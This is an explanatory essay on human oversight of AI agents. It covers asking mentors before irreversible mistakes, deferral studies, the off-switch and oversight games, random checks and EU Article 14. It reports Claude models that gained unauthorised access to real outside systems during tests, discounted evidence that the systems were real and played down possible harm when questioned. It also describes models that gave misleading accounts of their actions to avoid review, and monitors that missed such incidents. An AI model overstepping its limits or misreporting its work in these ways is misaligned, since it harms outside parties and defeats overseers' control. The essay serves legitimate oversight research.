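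The software developer Simon Willison objected in March 2026 that an AI-based check can give different verdicts on the same action. He prefers a sandbox that places fixed limits on the files and network connections an agent can reach. An agent with no connection to the production database can't delete it, whatever the check or the user approves. Anthropic replies that sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and many tasks need network access.

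### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

An agent can't safely learn to avoid permanent mistakes by trial and error, because it would have to make them first. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent tries to get through T rounds without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

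Small risks accumulate in this problem, so a 0.1% risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The agent's total risk must therefore stay close to the mentor's, which is a much stricter requirement than making few errors on average. The agent must also become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of rounds in which it asks for help must approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

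Plaut and colleagues first proved that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period, even if the mentor it asks would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into sections, and the agent can't learn anything about the right action in one section from the right action in another. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Adding sections makes each wrong guess less dangerous, but if the number of rounds grows faster than the number of sections, the total risk still grows without limit.

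The positive result depends on two main assumptions. One is *local generalisation*, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk at most proportional to the difference between the situations. The other is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family of rules that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

The agent then follows a rule and keeps improving it by asking the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the rule calls for an action that the mentor has not yet shown it in a similar situation. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the other questions limit how dangerous each mistake can be. Under these assumptions, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero.

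The agent may still need a lot of help. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the total number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). When T rises from 1,000 to a million, the bound on the rate of asking falls by 68% if n is 1, but only 15% if n is 10.

This first model compares the agent with the mentor only in the situations the agent meets, so an agent could steer itself into a bad situation and still score well by then acting as the mentor would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. It splits the shortfall into the loss from reaching worse situations and the loss from choosing worse actions in them. Under similar assumptions, it proves that the average shortfall and the rate of asking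 can both approach zero, even if the agent can never start again.

Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, and it has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar cases perfectly. The mentor in both models also follows a fixed policy, so its answers don't get worse as it handles more questions. The guarantees are relative to this mentor, and an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be equally careless.

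### Testing agents that hand over control

Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench to test agents that learn when to yield control to an expert and when to take it back. A *novice* agent first masters a set of training tasks without access to the expert. The tasks then change, for example to larger mazes, and at each step a rule determines whether the novice or the expert acts. The 19 environments include mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, and all the experts are programs. Each method's score combines its results over a range of penalties for using the expert.

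The designer has to tune the rule for when to ask before the expert is available. Danesh and colleagues did this by training a deliberately weaker novice and using the ordinary novice in place of the expert. Methods tuned this way scored best in 14 of the 19 environments.

None of the 23 methods was best in more than three environments. In several environments, handing decisions over at random, with only the frequency tuned, beat more sophisticated methods. The trained detector of unfamiliar inputs often did worse than simple probability scores. This is a problem for the theory of asking a mentor, because its proofs assume perfect detection.

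Danesh and colleagues showed that better rules exist by training a rule on the test tasks themselves, with the expert present. Performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 of the 19, such rules did better when their input included the situation itself than when it was only the novice's internal signals. An agent that has learned only to do a task may therefore carry little usable information about when it needs help. Each test applied a fixed penalty for using the expert's help, so the benchmark doesn't show how well these methods would work with a tired or busy person.

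### Agents that had reason to stop

In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that everything they reached was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

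Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model could recognise signs that the systems were real, but it rarely did so during the task. When researchers showed separate copies each result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

Recognising that the systems might be real was not enough to make the model stop. The researchers replayed the incident from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but it still acted outside the test's boundaries in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. A better estimate of r doesn't help if the agent doesn't use it to decide whether to ask.

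Researchers asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When the possible damage is large, a 5% chance is enough reason to ask a person. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%. Across many such exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time.

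Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch worked best immediately before an action. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. An instruction at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the time the model needs it. Telling the model directly that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

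The other models failed in different ways. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a copy. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and went on to break into outside systems. An agent can act on its doubts only if its designers give it a way to stop or reach a person.

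Anthropic found that monitors reading the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Auto mode's separate check, which doesn't read the reasoning, would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% rate may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do on a real network.

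## What this implies for oversight that sends hard cases to humans

The agents in those incidents had reason to stop and ask a person but carried on. Many plans for supervising large amounts of AI work depend on the agent asking, or on another system deciding when a person should review the work.

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 pieces of work a day, and its reviewers have time to examine 1,000 properly. If they read everything, they could give each piece only a hundredth of that attention, so automated checkers examine every piece, approve most of them and send people the 1,000 where human judgement should help most. If the checkers improve enough to halve the share that needs a person, the same reviewers can supervise twice as much work.

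Sending hard cases to humans addresses one problem of scalable oversight, the shortage of human attention. When a system outperforms its reviewers overall, this helps only if the reviewers still do better than the system on the cases they receive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

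### Evidence that choosing cases saves human effort

Some of the largest savings come from *preference labels*, which record which of two answers a person prefers. Developers use them in large numbers to train language models. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label every pair of answers, then used people to correct the labels most likely to be wrong:

1. They trained a *reward model*, which scores answers, on the language model's labels.
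2. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores agreed with the labels. Labels with strong agreement were mostly right, and the mistakes were concentrated at the other end.
3. They reversed the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly, and used human labels for the next pairs in the ranking.
4. They trained a new reward model on the more reliable machine labels and the human ones, counting each human label several times, and repeated the process.

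On a set of conversations, human labels for 6% of the data raised agreement with human preferences from 74.7% for the language model alone to 89.6%. On summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. For the conversations, each of these labels raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a label for a randomly chosen pair.

The human labels came from existing datasets, so nobody had to judge a long run of unusually difficult pairs. The test also treated the recorded human preference as correct, which means people could not score worse than the machine.

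Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, added a guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's to language models that judge pairs of answers. On one set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people when it judged every pair. A chain of models that judged only when confident reached 80% while covering 79% of the pairs. The models' ordinary confidence scores overestimated their agreement with people, so Jung and colleagues measured confidence by having each model imitate several annotators and checking how often the imitations agreed.

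People can be wrong about facts, so the test is harder there. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI fact-checker with 475 people on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and a majority vote of the people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the web evidence the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This is good evidence from real people that deferral can help even when the AI is better on average.

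Escalating selected cases can also improve the monitoring of agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which this approach caught about 15% more of the real problems than spreading oversight over every case, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Dividing the judging among specialists

Some work covers too many fields for any one reviewer to judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking specialists only whether a case belongs to their own field. For example, a cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease.

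The method has one specialist for each of K possible answers and picks one of them at random for each case. If that specialist rules out their field, the evaluator checks whether the AI had chosen it. Let w be the share of ruled-out answers that the AI avoided. The estimate of the AI's accuracy is then

(K − 1) × w − (K − 2).

Suppose there are four fields and the AI is right on 70% of cases. On the other 30%, its answer matches the ruled-out field one time in three, which is 10% of all cases. So w is 90%, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Each partial answer carries less information than a full diagnosis, so measuring this accuracy equally precisely takes about 3.9 times as many partial answers as full diagnoses. With 16 fields and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71 times as many.

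On a set of medical abstracts, combining full and partial labels gave an accuracy estimate of 69.7%, close to the 70.4% from full labels alone. However, Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' answers from the known correct ones, so no specialist was wrong about their own field. The method estimates how often a system is right without identifying which outputs are wrong, so a company could use it to decide whether to trust a system, but not which work to hold back.

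These results support selective review when four things are true:

- The system can recognise the cases that need a person.
- People have time to judge those cases properly.
- They do better on them than the machine would.
- The signal that selects the cases is honest.

### Recognising the cases

Deferring a case to a human is useful when the model is wrong and people are right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The 952 test questions covered general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception.

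A majority vote of the people was right on 49.9% of the questions, and the model was right on 68.9%. Choosing between them by confidence gave 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect rejector would therefore have reached about 78%, and the confidence-based rules achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain.

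The confidence signal was weakest on the questions closest to safety work. On three sets about deception, including one that tested whether an AI agent was sabotaging its task, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In one set, though, people recognised attempts at manipulation while the model recognised technical threats. A rejector that used the type of case to decide what to send to a human might therefore succeed where one based on confidence fails.

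### Time to judge them properly

Jain and colleagues' raters judged between 13 and 25 sentences an hour, depending on the round of the study, and the system combined several people's answers for each sentence. At 15 an hour, getting five opinions on each of 1,000 sentences would take 333 hours, or a full day's work for about 42 people. An agent's work can be much longer than a sentence, so the company with 1,000 reviews a day may need a large staff or a much smaller quota. If the quota exceeds what the staff can handle, approval fatigue can make the extra reviews harmful.

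Reviewers also need time to practise. Individual raters' accuracy without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. The AI's evidence had helped them earlier, but in the last round it made no clear difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A company therefore has to keep testing how it assists reviewers as they improve. Their accuracy could also fall if automation leaves them with little practice, as Mitchell and colleagues fear.

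### When the hard cases are too hard for people

In Jain and colleagues' study, people did better than the AI where it was least confident. Xu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on 122 low-confidence questions, where people were right on 28.4% and the model on 37.7%. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not become significantly better at catching the model's mistakes.

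The tasks may explain much of the difference. Anyone with a search engine can check many factual claims, whereas some of Xu and colleagues' questions required advanced scientific knowledge, and their participants were not experts. Specialists might have done better, but a model can improve faster than they can, which is a problem for any rule based on accuracy.

Suppose a model is right on 60% of a set of hard cases and human reviewers are right on 70%. Sending those cases to the reviewers improves accuracy. If a later model is right on 85% of the same cases, it should keep them. Some cases will still be hard for the later model. It may be right on 55% of those, but reviewers may be right on only 50%. The best rule then sends reviewers none of them, even though the model gets nearly half of them wrong.

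The arithmetic is correct if the only options are the machine's answer and the reviewer's. Then coverage of nearly 100% shows that reviewers can't improve the answers, but gives no reason to think the answers are safe to use. Often, doing nothing is also an option. Chow's original rule allowed the machine to refuse without anyone else deciding the case. Likewise, a company can decline to run a program that neither its models nor its engineers can judge.

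It may also be impossible to measure whether the reviewer or the model is better. Estimating p and q requires correct answers, which nobody may have for the hardest work. *HyPAC* (2026), a method for dividing labelling between models and people, mostly treats human labels as the truth. If an evaluator treated reviewers' answers that way here, reviewers would look infallible, as radiologists do when their own reports serve as the labels. If the evaluator used a stronger model's answers as the truth, any mistake that the two models shared would count in the deployed model's favour. Later events can settle some cases, such as whether a program crashed, but may come too late to prevent harm.

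It isn't clear how soon deferral will stop improving accuracy. Jain and colleagues expect AI systems to keep some unexpected weaknesses even in fields where they are better than people overall. Better evidence and tools can also make reviewers more accurate. But an oversight scheme that involves people only to improve accuracy will involve them less each time the model improves.

### Reasons to defer that do not depend on accuracy

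A hospital's model might predict with 98% accuracy whether patients will consent to an operation. The surgeon still has to ask them, because the decision belongs to the patient. If a designer treated this authority as a quantity to trade off against accuracy, like the consultation cost c, a sufficiently accurate model could stop asking. It makes more sense to treat the authority as a constraint, so that these decisions always go to the person entitled to make them. That person can still delegate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* proposes that people delegate only particular categories of decision, by consent, and can take them back at any time.

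It is also fairer to make someone explain a decision and answer for its effects if they had a real chance to change it. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers must know they are allowed to override the system and must be able to do so without harming their careers. An employer who rewards only the number of cases closed could fail to meet that requirement.

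When people disagree about values, there may be no single right answer against which to measure p or q. A model can learn to predict what most people would choose, but counting every other answer as an error doesn't settle whose view should prevail. Jain and colleagues point out that people are more accurate by definition about their own preferences. This is a reason to ask the people affected, not necessarily the reviewer on shift. Asking someone isn't enough if the machine shapes their answer, as it did for the analysts who adopted the side that a coin flip had assigned to an agent.

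Finally, people may need to correct the system's goal. Suppose an agent's goal is to close as many customer complaints as possible. It may predict very accurately which replies will make customers give up, and no human could help it close more. But its estimate of its own accuracy can't reveal that the goal is wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when a machine has reason to accept this kind of correction. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. Its objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0 to the human, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

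If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the human's choice then gives it useful information. The table also includes the case of a human who sometimes makes the wrong choice, equally often for good and bad actions.

| Robot's belief about the action | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which waiting is worse |
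|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +10, 20% chance of −30 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 43% |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −30 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |

A robot should wait for even a rather unreliable human when it is uncertain, but only for a very reliable one when it is confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

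They also derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E[π′(U)] is its average slope. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices respond strongly to the action's real value. The second term is the value that would be lost by waiting if the human overruled the robot at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

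The game explains why a system might defer even when it knows more facts than the human, since the human knows more about what they want. But a robot that is confidently wrong about the human's wishes has little reason to defer. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because that would make it much less useful. The game also assumes that the human's choice is the only source of information about U. If there are other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

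### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends this problem to a series of decisions. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action, and a control layer chooses whether to act or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the control layer asks and the human oversees.

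The main theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*, in which any change in one player's behaviour changes that player's payoff and one shared quantity by the same amount. The second is that the part of the human's payoff outside the shared quantity doesn't fall when the AI asks less often. Under these assumptions, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the shared quantity rises by the same amount, so the human can't be worse off.

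The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, and the conclusion then follows almost automatically. Overman and Bayati also proved that if the shared reward penalises unsafe actions, questions and oversight, and some safe way of working together exists, then a safe arrangement with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither the AI nor the human can reduce the oversight penalty alone without giving up safety.

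The guarantee weakens if the two players' interests differ. Suppose each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. A move towards autonomy that benefits the AI can then reduce the human's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a difference of only 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 4.

In one test, an agent learned a route across a grid before the researchers added lava. Training the control layer and a simulated human together cut violations from about 15% to zero, and each intervened in about 28% of steps. In a second test, a language model played the human on 144 tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Asking and overseeing always led to a safe next step in these tests. The results therefore show that the two sides can learn to coordinate, but not that people would recognise the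 danger.

### A model that gains from avoiding review

In both games, the AI benefits from human control because it shares the human's goals, at least in large part. But if training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and reviewers often delay or block those tasks, training favours any behaviour that makes review less likely, such as reporting high confidence or leaving out a problem. This can happen without the agent planning it. A model with goals its developers would reject would also benefit from keeping outputs that reveal those goals away from reviewers.

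Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the model flags 1,000 for review. If its flags are honest and include 80 of the harmful outputs, reviewers who catch half of those they see will stop 40. If it flags only harmless outputs, even perfect reviewers will stop none, and after seeing 1,000 harmless outputs they may conclude that the model needs less supervision.

There is some evidence that models' reports are unreliable in this way. Mitchell and colleagues cite agents that gave misleading explanations of their actions or concealed failures. Anthropic's model also admitted possible harm more readily in a note it was told was private. These findings show that an oversight scheme should not depend only on a model reporting its own problems, though they don't establish that models deliberately avoid review.

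### Other ways to choose and review cases

One remedy is to have a separate system choose the cases, as Anthropic does with the check in its coding agent. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes another approach, which uses disagreement between language models to direct experts to difficult texts. A small amount of expert input helped the models revise their labelling instructions, which then worked better than instructions experts wrote by hand.

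A separate system helps more when its mistakes are independent of the first model's. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of cases, so disagreement reveals at least 90% of the first model's errors. If they give the same wrong answer on 5% of cases, disagreement reveals only half of them. Models trained on similar data may well share errors. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person. This saves human time, but if the stronger model makes the same mistake, no person will see it.

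A designer can also choose cases by how much damage an error would do. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends requiring human decisions based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. Under this rule, even an overconfident agent would have to ask before deleting a database. The rule fails when a dangerous action looks routine, and it doesn't make the reviewer any better at judging the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that asking about an irreversible action after taking it only notifies the human.

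Critique and debate are meant to improve the reviewer's judgement rather than the choice of cases. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Jain and colleagues found that a single round of debate neither helped nor misled people, while plain evidence helped. They suggest that debate is useful mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. If the reviewer can't understand the issue even with help, neither critique nor debate makes deferral accurate.

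Random checks don't depend on the model's confidence or on anyone's idea of what is dangerous. In the example with 100 harmful outputs and dishonest flags, suppose reviewers also examine 200 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs each day. Even if they recognise only half of the harmful outputs they see, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one on any given day. After five days, they would almost certainly have found one. But these checks, too, work only on harm that reviewers can recognise.

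Reviewers also need checking, which can be done by planting errors in some of the cases they review. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) calls such cases *sentinel tasks*. A company could use these tasks to find out which kinds of work its reviewers can judge before it relies on them for that work.

Each method covers different failures, so a company should divide its reviewers' time among them. The company with 1,000 reviews a day could reserve some for high-stakes actions and some for a random sample, and let a separate system choose the rest.

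### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee a system need to know what it can and can't do, guard against automation bias and make sense of its output. They must also be free to reject that output or shut the system down. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must give the job of overseeing it to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The paper implies that these duties will not apply until late 2027, and predicts that until then contracts will determine whether there is a real human fallback.

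Article 14 appears to leave room for deferral, because it requires that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present for each decision. But people can't override a decision they never learn about, so a company may struggle to show that its staff can oversee the other cases if they see only the deferred ones.

It is also hard to guarantee through training or job descriptions that people will be alert to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The paper warns that a regulator can't easily verify whether people are able to override a system. Sentinel tasks could provide some of that evidence.
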